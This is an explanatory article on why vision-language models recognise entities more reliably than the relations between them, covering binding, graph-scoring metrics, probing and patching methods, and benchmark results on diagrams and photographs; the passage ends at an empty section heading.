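# Why vision-language models recognise objects better than the relations between them

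## What a relation adds to a list of objects, and how the models process an image

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes in images and text. Some VLMs score how well a caption fits a picture, and others answer questions about the picture. Both kinds identify the objects in an image more reliably than the relations between them. This is a serious weakness when an image's meaning depends on those relations, as in a circuit diagram, a food web or a photograph of a collision.

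In one photograph a dog sits to the left of a sofa, and in another the sofa is to the left of the dog. The list of objects is "dog, sofa" for both. Adding adjectives doesn't distinguish them, since both show a brown dog and a grey sofa. The photographs differ only in which object fills which place in the relation "left of".

*The Perception of Relations* (Hafri and Firestone, 2021) describes two properties that set relations apart from features such as colour. First, a relation needs at least two things, so a cat can be round by itself but can only be "on" something else. Second, the order of those things matters for most relations, though not for all (two people meeting is an exception). ON(cat, mat) and ON(mat, cat), for example, describe different scenes. "The dog is left of the sofa" and "the sofa is right of the dog" state the same fact, so a model may use either phrasing, but it makes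 an error if it swaps the objects without also changing "left" to "right".

An entity here is a single thing shown in an image, such as an object in a photograph or a labelled box in a diagram. *Do Vision-Language Models Really Understand Visual Language?* (Hou, Giledereli and colleagues, 2024) divides the relations between entities into two types. An explicit relation is a connection drawn in the image, usually as an arrow or a line. An implicit relation comes from the arrangement of the entities, such as one being left of another. A flowchart can contain both types, and an arrow can run against the left-to-right order of the boxes. For example, the box "Start" may be to the left of the box "Check" while the arrow runs from "Check" back to "Start".

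### Binding features and binding roles

Feature binding means representing which features belong to the same entity. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and Webb, 2025) gives the standard example of an observer who needs feature binding to tell an image of a red square and a blue circle from one of a blue square and a red circle.

*Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes this precise with two binary strings. The feature code has one entry per feature, which is 1 if the feature occurs anywhere in the scene. The object code has one entry per possible object. With the features red, blue, square and circle, the feature code is (1, 1, 1, 1) for both images. With the objects ordered red square, blue circle, blue square, red circle, the object code is (1, 1, 0, 0) for the first image and (0, 0, 1, 1) for the second. The paper defines binding information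 as how many bits of information a model's internal vectors carry about the object code. If the two images are equally likely, binding information is at most one bit, and the feature code provides none of it.

Role binding means representing which entity fills which place in a relation. In *A Phone in a Basket Looks Like a Knife in a Cup* (2024), Hafri, Bonner and colleagues call the located object in a spatial relation the figure and the other object the reference. The roles in an action are usually called agent and patient. *Electrophysiological hallmarks for event relations and event roles in working memory*, a paper on human memory, separates two things that "the lion hit the elephant" adds to "the lion and the elephant": that one animal hit the other, and which one did the hitting. A model could therefore recognise the hitting but be wrong about which animal did it.

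A model could also succeed at feature binding and fail at role binding. In the first photograph, it would correctly call the dog brown and the sofa grey, but wrongly put the sofa on the left. *ROLECUE* (Abtahi and Maksud, 2026) tests this possibility with pairs of images in which a person in a red shirt pushes a person in a blue shirt, or the reverse. Attaching each colour to the right person is not enough to determine who pushes whom. The model must first identify who acts in the image, then who acts according to a sentence, and only then judge whether the sentence fits the image. A model that fails the last question may have misread the image or the sentence, or read both correctly but failed to connect them. It may also just tend to answer yes.

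The two kinds of binding overlap slightly. Huang and colleagues let location count as a feature, like colour, so a model that binds "left half" to the dog and "right half" to the sofa only has to compare the two locations to get the relation. Comparing features is not enough for arrows, because a box's colour, label and position alone do not determine which other boxes it points to. A model has to trace the arrow to both ends and tell the head from the tail.

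### Diagrams as graphs, and how tests score them

Hou and colleagues treat a diagram as a graph, which is a set of nodes and edges where each edge connects two nodes. The nodes are the entities. An arrow is a directed edge, so an arrow from A to B differs from an arrow from B to A.

A list of the nodes in a diagram leaves open which arrows connect them, and the number of possibilities can be counted. If a diagram has n labelled nodes, no arrow from a node to itself, and at most one arrow from any node to any other, then each node can have an arrow to each of the other n − 1. That gives n(n − 1) possible directed edges. Each edge can be present or absent independently of the rest, so there are 2 to the power n(n − 1) different graphs. Two nodes allow four graphs: no arrow, an arrow one way, an arrow the other way, or both arrows. Five nodes allow 20 possible edges and 1,048,576 graphs, all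 with the same list of five names. Adding a sixth node adds one name to the list and multiplies the number of graphs by 1,024.

Other relations allow fewer possibilities. With plain lines instead of arrows, five nodes allow ten lines and 1,024 graphs. Five objects in a row have only 120 possible left-to-right orders. Real diagrams are also more predictable than the raw count suggests, because a reader who knows that fish eat krill can guess one arrow in a food web without looking at it. A test of whether a model reads the arrows therefore has to use diagrams where such knowledge doesn't help, or measure how much it helps.

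The simplest tests are multiple choice, and their scores mean little without the chance level, which is the score expected from random guessing. Hou and colleagues offer one correct and three incorrect options, so chance is 25%. It is 50% when there are two captions to choose from.

For paired images, Li, Koh and Du (2024), in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, report both individual accuracy, which counts each image separately, and a stricter pair accuracy, which gives credit only if the model matches both images of a pair correctly. Independent guessing earns 25% on pair accuracy. A model that ignores roles and picks "the dog is left of the sofa" for both photographs, when it is true of only one, scores 50% on individual accuracy and 0% on pair accuracy. A model that cannot tell the two images apart and has a fixed preference for one caption should therefore have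 a pair accuracy far below chance.

Other tests ask the model to write out the whole graph, and researchers score the result with F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's entries that are correct) with recall (the share of the correct entries that the model found). F1 is twice the product of the two divided by their sum, here on a scale from 0 to 100. Suppose a diagram has five nodes and four arrows. The model names all five nodes and nothing else, so its node F1 is 100. It lists five arrows, of which three are right. Precision is 3/5, recall is 3/4, and edge F1 is about 67. If the scoring takes direction into account, a reversed arrow counts as two errors, a false entry and a missing one. Edge F1 has no fixed chance level, but listing every possible arrow gives a rough baseline. In this example, a model that lists all 20 finds the four real ones and scores 33.

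### From image to answer in a generative VLM

A generative VLM is a language model that receives visual input from a separate network. In most such models, according to *MS-Resampler* (2026), a vision encoder turns the image into vectors, a projector converts those vectors into a form the language model can use, and the language model answers in text.

For example, the vision encoder in LLaVA-1.5, an older open model that Li and colleagues examine, takes an image 336 pixels wide and high and cuts it into 24 rows of 24 patches, 576 in all, each 14 by 14 pixels. The encoder is a transformer, a network whose layers repeatedly update each vector with information from the others, so the vector for a patch of the dog's ear can come to carry information about the rest of the dog, and possibly about the sofa. The encoder outputs one vector per patch, and these vectors are the visual tokens.

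An adapter (also called a projector, connector or merger) then converts each visual token to the size and format of the language model's word vectors. In LLaVA-1.5 the adapter is a small two-layer network. The language model then handles the visual tokens much as it handles words. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes the patch vectors in the Qwen2.5-VL models as entering the context "like the embedding of any other token". The question follows as text, and the model generates its answer one token at a time, using the visual tokens and the preceding words.

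Newer models keep this plan but change the details. The adapter in Qwen3-VL compresses each two-by-two block of patch vectors into one visual token, which would reduce a 24 by 24 grid to 144 tokens (Qwen, 2025). Qwen3-VL also adds vectors from three intermediate levels of the vision encoder to the first three layers of the language model, so that it does not depend on the encoder's final output alone. A few designs, such as Chameleon and Emu3, abandon the plan and turn the image into discrete codes, which they process in the same stream as text (*Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers*, 2026).

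A relation can be lost at several points along this route. The encoder may never represent it, the adapter may drop it, or the language model may receive it but not use it, and the wrong answer looks the same in each case.

### One vector per image in a dual encoder

A dual encoder consists of an image encoder and a text encoder that work separately, turning an image and a caption into one vector each. It has no language model to generate an answer. The best-known example is CLIP. Its contrastive training pulls the vectors of an image and its own caption together and pushes the image's vector away from those of other captions.

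The image encoder has to pool its many patch vectors into one. CLIP does this with an extra vector, the [CLS] token, which belongs to no patch and collects information from all of them as it passes through the layers. The resulting image vector is called the pooled embedding. To score a caption, the model scales the image vector and the caption vector to length 1, then takes their inner product by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. It chooses the caption with the highest score.

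*How can embedding models bind concepts?* (Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh, 2026) defines binding in terms of such a score, and requires a model to recognise both concepts and objects. A model recognises concepts if every feature present in the scene scores higher than every absent one. It recognises objects if the same holds for combinations of features, so that "red square" scores higher than "blue square" whenever the scene contains a red square but no blue one.

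A single vector could pass the first test and still fail at relations. Suppose an encoder had one fixed vector for "dog" and one for "sofa" and added together the vectors for the objects it found. The sum would be the same however the objects were arranged, so the two photographs would receive the same embedding, and no caption could score higher with one than with the other. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) uses the term "BoWness" for a model's tendency to treat its input as an unordered set of concepts. A dual encoder doesn't have to work this way, because a pooled embedding has hundreds of entries and could in principle use some of them to encode which object is on the left.

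A failure in one architecture need not appear in the other. LLaVA-1.5 uses CLIP's vision encoder with its weights unchanged, but it takes the 576 patch vectors as input, while CLIP scores captions against only the pooled vector. If CLIP picks the wrong caption for the dog and the sofa, their positions may still be present in the patch vectors, which its score does not use directly. The error may also come from the text encoder, which can lose the caption's word order. A dual encoder computes its image vector without reference to any caption, whereas a generative VLM has the question and the visual tokens in the same context and can select the patches relevant to the question.

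Conversely, a pooled embedding that separates the two photographs does not guarantee that a language model will find the right tokens and turn them into the right words. To compare the two kinds of model on equal terms, Li and colleagues prompt the generative VLM to answer whether the figure shows a given text, and use the probability it assigns to "Yes" as its matching score.

### Probes and causal interventions

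Answers alone cannot show where in the pipeline a relation went missing. For that, researchers turn to the model's internal vectors.

A probe is a small classifier trained to read one property from those vectors. To test whether CLIP's pooled embedding encodes which object is on the left, one would collect embeddings of many dog-and-sofa photographs, label each "dog left" or "sofa left", train the probe on some and test it on the rest. If it scores well above 50%, the embedding contains the information in some form. Whether CLIP picks the right caption is a separate question, so Uselis and colleagues distinguish uni-modal binding, which a probe trained on one encoder's vectors can reveal, from cross-modal binding, which must be reflected in the match between image and text.

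Probe scores need controls, and Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews the main ones. Even a network with random weights preserves much of the information in its input, so a probe on the real model should beat a probe on a randomised one. A probe can also memorise its training data. One remedy is to train it again on shuffled labels and subtract that score from its score on the real labels. A probe that scores 90% on the real labels and 70% on the shuffled ones has a selectivity of 20 points. Powerful probes may also compute a property that the vectors don't directly encode, and for spatial relations even a simple probe can do this. If the vectors contain the horizontal positions of the dog and the sofa, a linear probe can subtract one from the other and output "left of", even if the model never makes the comparison. A probe's failure is also weak evidence that the information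 is missing, because a different probe, or the same probe on other vectors, might succeed.

The deeper limit is that a probe can find information that the model doesn't use. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) illustrates this with a tiny network that takes three numbers and computes three internal values: the sum of the first two, the sum of all three, and the third number by itself. Its output is the second internal value. For the input 2, 3, 4, the internal values are 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A probe can read the sum of the first two numbers perfectly from the first internal value, but replacing that 5 with any other number leaves the output at 9.

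Overwriting a value in this way is a causal intervention. The most common form is activation patching, which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, define as overwriting some internal vectors during one run with vectors saved from a run on a different input. *PatchLens* (2026) gives a text example in which the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A third run repeats the Colosseum prompt with one internal vector copied from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that vector carried information that the model uses. With images, one would save the visual tokens from the photograph with the dog on the left, paste them into a run on the other photograph, and see whether the answer flips. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, apply both methods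 to a vision transformer that counts simple shapes, and treat what information is present and what information is used as separate questions.

Interventions can also mislead. An answer may stay unchanged because the network holds a second copy of the relevant information, so *PatchLens* is a little quick to conclude that the information was somewhere else. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) analyses a related problem, that an experimenter can miss interactions by patching one place at a time. For example, if the output is the product of two internal values, both 0 in the run under study and both 1 in another run, copying either value alone from the other run leaves the output at 0, while copying both changes it to 1. Relations are prone to this problem because the dog tokens and the sofa tokens may each hold half of the information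 needed for the answer.

*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) notes from earlier work that a patch can change the model's answer through a pathway that is dormant in normal operation, though researchers dispute how common this is. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends several tests before crediting a component with a behaviour. One is necessity, the share of performance lost when the experimenter disables the component. If accuracy on left-right questions falls from 80% to 20%, the necessity score is 0.75. Another is sufficiency, how much of the performance remains when only that component keeps its normal values. A third is specificity, whether disabling the component mainly affects the behaviour being tested. If disabling it also leaves the model unable to name the dog or the sofa, the drop on left-right questions is no evidence that the component handles position.

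## Entity questions and relation questions about the same diagrams

The most direct way to measure the gap is to ask about the entities and the relations in the same kind of diagram. Hou and colleagues tested nine generative VLMs this way in 2024: GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, three sizes of Qwen2-VL, and one model each from the LLaMA, LLaVA and Molmo families. The study appeared at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. All nine models are now old, so the scores describe the models of 2024.

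A program made the synthetic diagrams by picking two to nine entities at random from a pool of 377 (such as penguin, sandwich and award ribbon), placing them on a canvas as words or icons, and drawing a random number of arrows between them. Knowledge about the entities therefore doesn't help anyone guess which ones are connected. Each experiment used 1,000 of these diagrams by default. The suite also has 1,001 real diagrams from two existing datasets. Of these, 462 show food webs and food chains, 205 show life cycles, and the rest show circuits, planetary systems, water and carbon cycles, and the layers of planets and stars.

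Recognition questions asked which of four entities was in the diagram, which of four labels was to the left of the cow, or which of four pairs was connected. Counting questions asked how many labels there were, how many were to the left of the cow, or how many entities were connected to it. The prompt told the models to reason step by step. All entities in the relation questions were words, so trouble with icons could not lower the scores on those questions.

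The accuracies below, in per cent, come from the paper's tables, which differ slightly from some averages in its prose. Chance is 25%.

| Synthetic diagrams | Recognition, nine-model average | Counting, nine-model average | Recognition, GPT-4o | Counting, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entities as words | 87.5 | 81.8 | 99.2 | 100.0 |
| Entities as icons | 77.5 | 71.4 | 92.6 | 94.9 |
| Implicit relations | 67.0 | 40.9 | 77.3 | 55.3 |
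| Explicit relations | 58.9 | 52.6 | 76.6 | 70.2 |

The averages include LLaVA, which scored 38.9% on entities written as words and was close to chance on nearly everything else. Without it, recognition averages 93.6% for word entities and 61.9% for explicit relations, so the gap widens from 29 points to 32.

The counting scores are harder to interpret. GPT-4V's 34.4% on counting implicit relations is above chance, though Hou and colleagues describe it as nearly equivalent to random guessing. Over 1,000 questions, a guesser would score within about three points of 25% in 95% of cases. GPT-4V got some information from the diagram, or at least favoured the likelier numbers. Small errors also add up in counting. To count the labels to the left of the cow among eight others, a model has to make eight comparisons, and if it gets each one right 90% of the time, it gets all eight right only 43%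 of the time. A low counting score can therefore result from modest errors in recognition, without any separate weakness in reasoning. The prompt also matters a great deal. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's accuracy at counting word entities fell from 100% to 64.1%. The recognition scores are the better guide to the gap, although the prompt affects them too, and GPT-4o scored 61.8% on explicit relations without step-by-step reasoning.

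### Do misread labels explain the gap?

Some relation errors could really be entity errors, because a model that misreads "penguin" can't report what the penguin is connected to. GPT-4o picked the right word entity 99.2% of the time. If its errors on different labels are independent, it should recognise both endpoints of a connection in about 98% of cases (0.992 × 0.992). If it must read all four pairs on offer before choosing, it has at most eight different labels to recognise, and should get them all right in about 94% of cases (0.992⁸). Its measured accuracy on explicit relations was 76.6%, lower than either estimate.

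The two-endpoint calculation predicts 98% for the largest Qwen2-VL, which scored 70.3%, and 96% for GPT-4V, which scored 61.6%. For Gemini, which scored 88.1% on word entities, it predicts about 78%, but the model scored 68.5%. Misread labels could therefore account for roughly half of Gemini's gap between entity and relation questions. They account for very little of the gap for Qwen2-VL, GPT-4V and GPT-4o.

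Hou and colleagues also checked whether the arrows were just hard to see. They enlarged the arrowheads by up to a factor of two, varied the line width from half to four times the original, and coloured the arrows black, red or blue. Average recognition accuracy fell by a little under two points. Showing the models four solved examples first also lowered recognition accuracy, by about three points.

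### Are the two kinds of question equally hard?

The entity and relation questions differ in their wrong options as well as their subject. In the paper's example of an entity question, the options are bus, hexagon, horse and piggy bank, and only the piggy bank is in the diagram, so the model just has to find which of the four is present. In the example for explicit relations, the options are pairs made up from gorilla, sandwich, penguin and award ribbon, and the diagram contains all four, so recognising the entities doesn't rule out any option. A fairer entity question would have wrong options that are also in the diagram.

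A supplementary experiment comes close to this. Hou and colleagues placed the labels on a three-by-three grid and asked, for instance, which of four labels was in the bottom row. In their example, the three wrong labels are in the other rows. The question concerns the location of only one entity. GPT-4o scored 89.5%, about ten points below its score for finding a word and 13 above its score for arrows. The nine-model average was 71.6%, so more than half of the drop from 87.5% to 58.9% appeared on a question that involved no relation between entities. The comparison isn't clean, since finding a row is a different skill from reading a word. Still, a good part of the average gap may come from harder options and generally weak localisation. The models also did markedly worse on labels near the centre of the grid, which has nothing to do with relations.

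An implicit-relation question can sometimes be partly answered by elimination. In the paper's example, the question is which label is to the right of the fishing pole, and the options are hummingbird, nail, van and square. Neither the hummingbird nor the nail is in the diagram, so a model that reads the labels and guesses between the remaining two would be right half the time. If other questions were built the same way, the higher average for implicit relations (67.0% against 58.9%) is no evidence that position is easier to read than arrows.

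The arrow questions are lenient in that they ask only which pair is connected, not which way the arrow points. A model can therefore be right about the penguin and the sandwich without telling the arrow's head from its tail, so the questions don't test role binding.

The answer options themselves can also cause errors. *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias* (2026) collects cases in which a model chooses correctly between two spatial words but consistently switches to a third when that word is added as an option. The paper traces these errors to the language model and reports that the correct relation is still available internally. A low score on multiple-choice relation questions can therefore make a model's perception of relations seem worse than it is.

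### Knowledge in place of arrows

GPT-4V, GPT-4o and Gemini averaged 81.1% on relation recognition in real diagrams when the question called for background knowledge, compared with 68.9% on the arrows in synthetic diagrams. Hou and colleagues had expected lower scores on real diagrams, because these are busier and many questions about them also require some biology or physics. They attribute the higher scores to a knowledge shortcut, in which the model recognises the entities and answers from what it knows about them, without following the arrows.

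Their best evidence comes from rebuilding the synthetic diagrams with links that make sense. They counted two entities as related if their word vectors, which are numerical representations learned from how words occur in text, had a cosine similarity above 0.5. This gave 1,901 meaningful links among the 377 entities. In one new diagram, which contains a cylinder, a rectangle, a doll and a toy, it is easy to guess that the doll is connected to the toy. Average recognition of explicit relations rose from 58.9% to 70.9%. All nine models improved, by between 3.7 points (Gemini) and 18.1 points (LLaMA).

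Counting accuracy barely changed on the rebuilt diagrams, rising from 52.6% to 53.3%. It should have improved more if these diagrams were simply easier, for instance because they had fewer arrows. The result fits with the models using knowledge, which makes some pairs more plausible than others but helps little with the exact number of arrows.

A second comparison uses pairs of questions about the same real diagram. In one food web, the questions ask what is "connected to Shrew" and what is "the predator of Shrew", and the correct answer to both is the great horned owl. The models did better on relation questions that required knowledge, even though the predator question, for example, is harder in principle because it depends on the direction of the arrow and on what arrows mean in a food web. Across all the real diagrams, they averaged 68.7% on relation questions that required knowledge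 and 60.0% on those that didn't. For entity questions the difference was only about three points.

Some of that difference probably comes from the wording. For a diagram of the Earth's orbit, the knowledge-free question asked which entity was connected to June, and the expected answer was September. GPT-4V and GPT-4o both chose "summer", which is a reasonable answer. The knowledge question about the same diagram asked what came after the Earth in summer, and offered full moon, perigee, Earth in fall and Earth in June. Anyone could answer that without the diagram. This illustrates the shortcut well, but it also means the two sets of questions differ in clarity and in the quality of their wrong options.

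Hou and colleagues also sorted the real diagrams by number of entities. Accuracy on entity questions stayed about the same as the diagrams grew, while accuracy on relation questions fell noticeably. They take this as further support for the shortcut, but the pattern fits poor arrow reading better. A model that answered purely from knowledge would identify the shrew's predator equally well in a small food web and a large one, since there are four options either way. The decline suggests that the models got some of their answers from the arrows and read them less accurately when there were many.

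In a case study, Hou and colleagues made two copies of a food web, one with its arrows deleted and one with them replaced by random arrows. They asked GPT-4o two questions about the original and each copy, one about a predator and the other about the number of food chains. GPT-4o gave the same answers for all three diagrams. The copy without arrows is weaker evidence, because the prompt demanded one of the options and the biologically correct answer was a sensible choice. The diagram with random arrows did support different answers, and GPT-4o missed them. This shows that the model can ignore arrows altogether, but two questions about one food web can't show how often it does so.

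Instructions don't seem to stop GPT-4o from relying on prior knowledge. Its accuracy stayed about the same when it was told to inspect only the diagram and not to use that knowledge.

Layout can also serve as a shortcut. *Can Visual Encoder Learn to See Arrows?* (2025) gives three examples in which GPT-4o had to transcribe a diagram as code. It inferred the connections from the usual top-down order in one and from the meanings of the labels in another. It struggled with the third, which offered neither cue. Random synthetic diagrams remove both cues, which helps explain why models score lower on them than on real diagrams.

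If knowledge helps enough, models can score higher on relation questions than on entity questions. *Chimera* (Chi, Hou and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 open models on 1,500 diagrams from Wikipedia, chosen because the models had probably seen much of Wikipedia in training. The models averaged 85.8% on relation questions and 80.6% on entity questions, and Chi and colleagues conclude that the models recalled facts about the relations. But when the models received each diagram's content as plain sentences, they still scored higher on relation questions, at 91.4% against 89.5%, so about two of the five points have nothing to do with seeing.

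The entity questions in *Chimera* also require more than recognising a thing. One asks which colour stands for the television channel ITV4 in a graph, so the model has to match a colour to a name. Some models did about as well on the entity questions when a blank image replaced the diagram, so the wording gave away some answers. These problems make *Chimera* weak evidence that relations are easier than entities, though it is still good evidence that familiar diagrams inflate scores.

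### Evidence from newer models

No one seems to have published a rerun of the 2024 suite on current frontier models. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Diagram Understanding (VLM diagram comprehension)* lists the answers to 32,764 of its items, but only for GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4V. Researchers have scored 2026 models on extracting whole diagrams, which is a different task.

The closest thing to a rerun is *Investigating Relational Reasoning in VLMs* (Geetha, Rakhmasari and colleagues, 2026), a student project at ETH Zurich. It tested Qwen3-VL-4B, a small model from 2025, on images of two to five coloured shapes. Half of the images had arrows, and the other half showed relations by position alone. Because the shapes were plain, the model could not rely on background knowledge. It scored 96.7% on counting shapes and 96.8% on whether a colour was present, but 61.8% on relative position and 51.2%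 on which objects were connected. At least one newer model therefore still answers questions about entities better than questions about relations.

Arrow direction is an exception to the pattern, at 92.1%. The direction question names both shapes, for example by asking where the arrow between the cyan circle and the orange rectangle points. This reveals that an arrow exists and where it is, and leaves only two plausible answers. The connection question doesn't identify a connected pair, so the model has to search all the pairs. Geetha and colleagues draw the same contrast. Chance is about 50% on the direction question, so the model usually distinguished the head from the tail when the question identified the arrow. Finding a connection, which the 2024 suite measured, seems to be harder for this model than reading an arrow's direction.

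The position score needs some caution because the program assigned each pair of shapes only one relation: left, right, above or below, according to their main axis of separation. A shape that is mostly to the left and slightly above is both, so a model could correctly answer "above" and still lose the point if both words were among the options.

Geetha and colleagues repeated the test after removing one shape or one relation from each image. Accuracy on arrow direction fell to 76.4% and on counting to 74.1%, while accuracy on position rose slightly, to 64.5%. They take the rise as a sign that the model answers position questions from statistical regularities rather than from the image. The rise is weak evidence for this, because removing a shape also simplifies the scene, which could make the questions easier.

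### Relations invented from what usually occurs together

In a photograph, too, a model can guess the relation from the objects. A man photographed with a horse is often riding it, so a model that recognises the man and the horse may report that he is riding when he is only standing beside it. Researchers usually call such a false report a hallucination.

*Evaluating and Analyzing Relationship Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2024) introduced R-Bench, a set of yes/no questions that pairs each relation question with two questions about whether objects are present. All four models tested scored lower on relations than on objects, by 3 to 10 points. Qwen-VL, the best of them, scored 86.6% on objects and 79.2% on relations. Because half of the correct answers are "no", we can calculate how often a model accepts something false from its published accuracy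 and recall. Qwen-VL accepted about 6% of absent objects and 27% of false relations, while LLaVA-1.5 accepted 41% of absent objects and 54% of false relations.

Wu and colleagues link the invented relations to training captions in which a relation often appears with another relation, a particular subject or a particular object. They also found that the models tended to rely on the language model's common sense and neglect the image. *ChainMPQ* (2025) describes a similar result for MMRel, a set of about 10,000 yes/no questions on spatial, action and comparative relations. Many models answered yes when the image didn't support the relation.

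*Mitigating Action-Relation Hallucinations in LVLMs via Relation-aware Visual Enhancement* (2026) presents a method for reducing such errors and tests it on R-Bench and MMRel with older models such as LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP. Accuracy on action relations rose in every case, but the gain ranged from 0.5% to 23% of the original score.

Models score much lower on questions designed to prevent guessing. In *Can Multimodal Large Language Models Understand Spatial Relations?*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) designed 5,392 questions about ordinary photographs to be unanswerable from prior knowledge alone. The best model scored 48.1%, while people scored 98.4%. Some questions also require the model to take another viewpoint, so not all of the gap comes from failing to recognise the relation.

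Prior knowledge leads models to invent entities as well. *ReactBench* (2026) uses photographs from which an object has been edited out, and studies cases in which a model wrongly identifies the object as present. It sorts these errors by what prompted them: a visible thing that the object is part of, a person's activity in which it has a role, or a kind of scene to which it belongs. Entities may therefore seem safe from knowledge shortcuts only because most photographs contain what one would expect.

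Answering that requires images that contradict expectations about both entities and relations. *Pixels Versus Priors* (2025) constructs such images for one feature, colour, and one relation, relative size, contradicting facts such as that strawberries are red and larger than flies. Lin, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?*, test a wider range with generated pictures of things like a cat towering over a city. They asked six questions about each picture and scored it by the weakest answer. GPT-4.1, the best of eight older models, fell from 86.1% on ordinary generated pictures to 60.0% on the strange ones, where people scored 96.0%. The ordinary pictures were partly a test of common sense, because the models still answered about 95% of the commonsense questions correctly when Lin and colleagues replaced the pictures with noise.

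They then selected questions whose correct answer contradicts what usually occurs together. With five options, chance was 20%, and the eight models averaged about 37% on the category of an object and 42% on the relation between two objects. GPT-4.1 scored 46% on both. When the correct answer was unexpected, models were at least as bad at naming objects as at reporting relations, so they may do better on entities in ordinary photographs partly because those entities are predictable. Predictability can't explain the result on Hou and colleagues' random diagrams, where no label was more likely than another and GPT-4o still found the right word 99.2% of the time.

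## Recovering every connection in a diagram

Each of the 2024 diagram questions asked about one thing and offered four answers. A stricter task is to give the model only the image and have it write out the whole graph, meaning every entity and every connection. Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Knossos and Ariadne* that a model can answer individual questions correctly while omitting, reversing or inventing other connections. Writing out the graph exposes all of these errors. The model also gets less help, because it has no options to choose from and no question that reveals where an arrow is.

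A food web with five organisms might have six arrows, each running from the food to the eater: grass to rabbit, grass to mouse, rabbit to fox, mouse to fox, rabbit to owl and mouse to owl. If a model names all five organisms but misses the arrow from mouse to owl and writes "fox to rabbit" instead of "rabbit to fox", its node F1 is 100. Four of the five arrows it lists are right, so precision is 4/5, recall is 4/6 and edge F1 is about 73. Edge F1 would have been about 91 if the model had only missed the arrow, so the reversal lowers the score by twice as much as the omission.

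Guo and colleagues count a plain line, or an arrow with two heads, as two edges, one in each direction. A model that finds every plain line but lists each in only one direction has perfect precision and 50% recall on those lines, which gives an edge F1 of 67.

### The gap on generated diagrams

Knossos, which Guo and colleagues released in October 2026, contains 19,200 computer-generated diagrams in six domains: food webs, computer networks, workflows, natural processes, circuits and route maps. They set aside 1,200 for testing, 200 per domain, and used the rest for training. A program picks each graph before drawing it, so the answer key matches the image. An average diagram has about 13 nodes and 23 edges. At that size, a model that listed every possible arrow would have an edge F1 of about 26.

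The models in this table wrote out each graph in a single response.

| Model | Node F1 | Edge F1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.6 | 41.2 | 55.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 95.2 | 46.1 | 49.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96.3 | 54.7 | 41.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.4 | 70.4 | 27.0 |
| GPT-5.6 | 96.8 | 81.1 | 15.7 |

GPT-4o already scored within a point of the best of these models at listing nodes, so nearly all of the progress since 2024 has been in identifying edges. The gap between node and edge scores has shrunk from 55 points for GPT-4o to 16 for GPT-5.6, but it remains close to 50 for a small open model like Qwen3-VL-8B. Nobody seems to have published Knossos scores for models released since September 2026, so the gap may now be smaller for the best models.

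Even when edge F1 is high, most graphs can contain an error. If a model had a 97% chance of getting each edge right, independently of the others, it would recover all the edges in only about half of diagrams with 23 edges.

### Which diagrams cause the errors

The averages hide large differences between domains.

| Domain | GPT-5.6 nodes | GPT-5.6 edges | Opus 5 nodes | Opus 5 edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
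| Food webs | 99.9 | 61.9 | 99.9 | 54.7 |
| Networks | 99.2 | 91.0 | 99.9 | 51.1 |
| Workflows | 99.2 | 80.5 | 99.9 | 85.6 |
| Natural processes | 98.8 | 89.6 | 99.2 | 96.5 |
| Circuits | 88.9 | 77.0 | 90.5 | 56.9 |
| Route maps | 94.7 | 86.6 | 95.1 | 77.5 |

Node errors also lower the edge score, because both endpoints of an edge must match the answer key. GPT-5.6 scores 88.9 on circuit components, so by the calculation used for the 2024 questions, it would get both endpoints right for about 79% of the edges. Its edge score is 77.0, so misidentified components could account for most of its edge errors on circuits, though this estimate is rough because an F1 score isn't quite a probability. In food webs, GPT-5.6 names almost every organism correctly but scores only 61.9 on edges, so nearly all of its edge errors there are errors about the connections.

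GPT-5.6 does far better on networks than on food webs, even though the hardest networks have more connections (23 to 31) than the hardest food webs (14 to 22), so the number of connections doesn't explain the low score on food webs. The food webs mix one-way arrows, two-way arrows and plain lines, and the denser ones add long-range links. Knowing who eats whom isn't enough to recover the connections, because most of them are biologically plausible but so are many that the program left out.

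GPT-5.6's edge F1 falls from 94.4 on simple diagrams to 84.9 on medium and 76.8 on difficult ones. Difficult diagrams have more nodes, more edges and more crossings, so these scores don't show how much each contributes to the drop. Some diagrams may also be hard for people to read. Guo and colleagues inspected early batches by eye, but used GPT-4o to screen the final images for legibility, and it rejected only 23 of 19,223.

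Arrow direction seems to matter little. On route maps, GPT-5.6 scored 86.7 when the connections were one-way, 86.7 when they ran both ways and 86.2 when the map mixed the two. Guo and colleagues conclude that direction is no longer a major bottleneck. That fits the earlier result for Qwen3-VL-4B, which was much better at telling which way a given arrow pointed than at finding which shapes were connected. But the route-map comparison covers only one domain, and just 68 of its 200 maps had any two-way connections.

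Claude Opus 5 has the highest score of these models on natural processes, at 96.5, but scores only 51.1 on networks, where most connections are plain lines. If it often listed a plain line in only one direction, its network score could not rise much above 67, even if it detected every line. Part of its 27-point gap may therefore come from how it lists undirected connections.

Once GPT-5.6 has found which two nodes a line connects, it almost always gets the line's type right. Three of the domains have a legend that assigns a meaning to each type of line, and a stricter score counts an edge as correct only if the model reports both the right endpoints and the right type. In these domains, GPT-5.6 averages 84.4 on ordinary edge F1 and 84.0 on the stricter score.

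### Following one line among many

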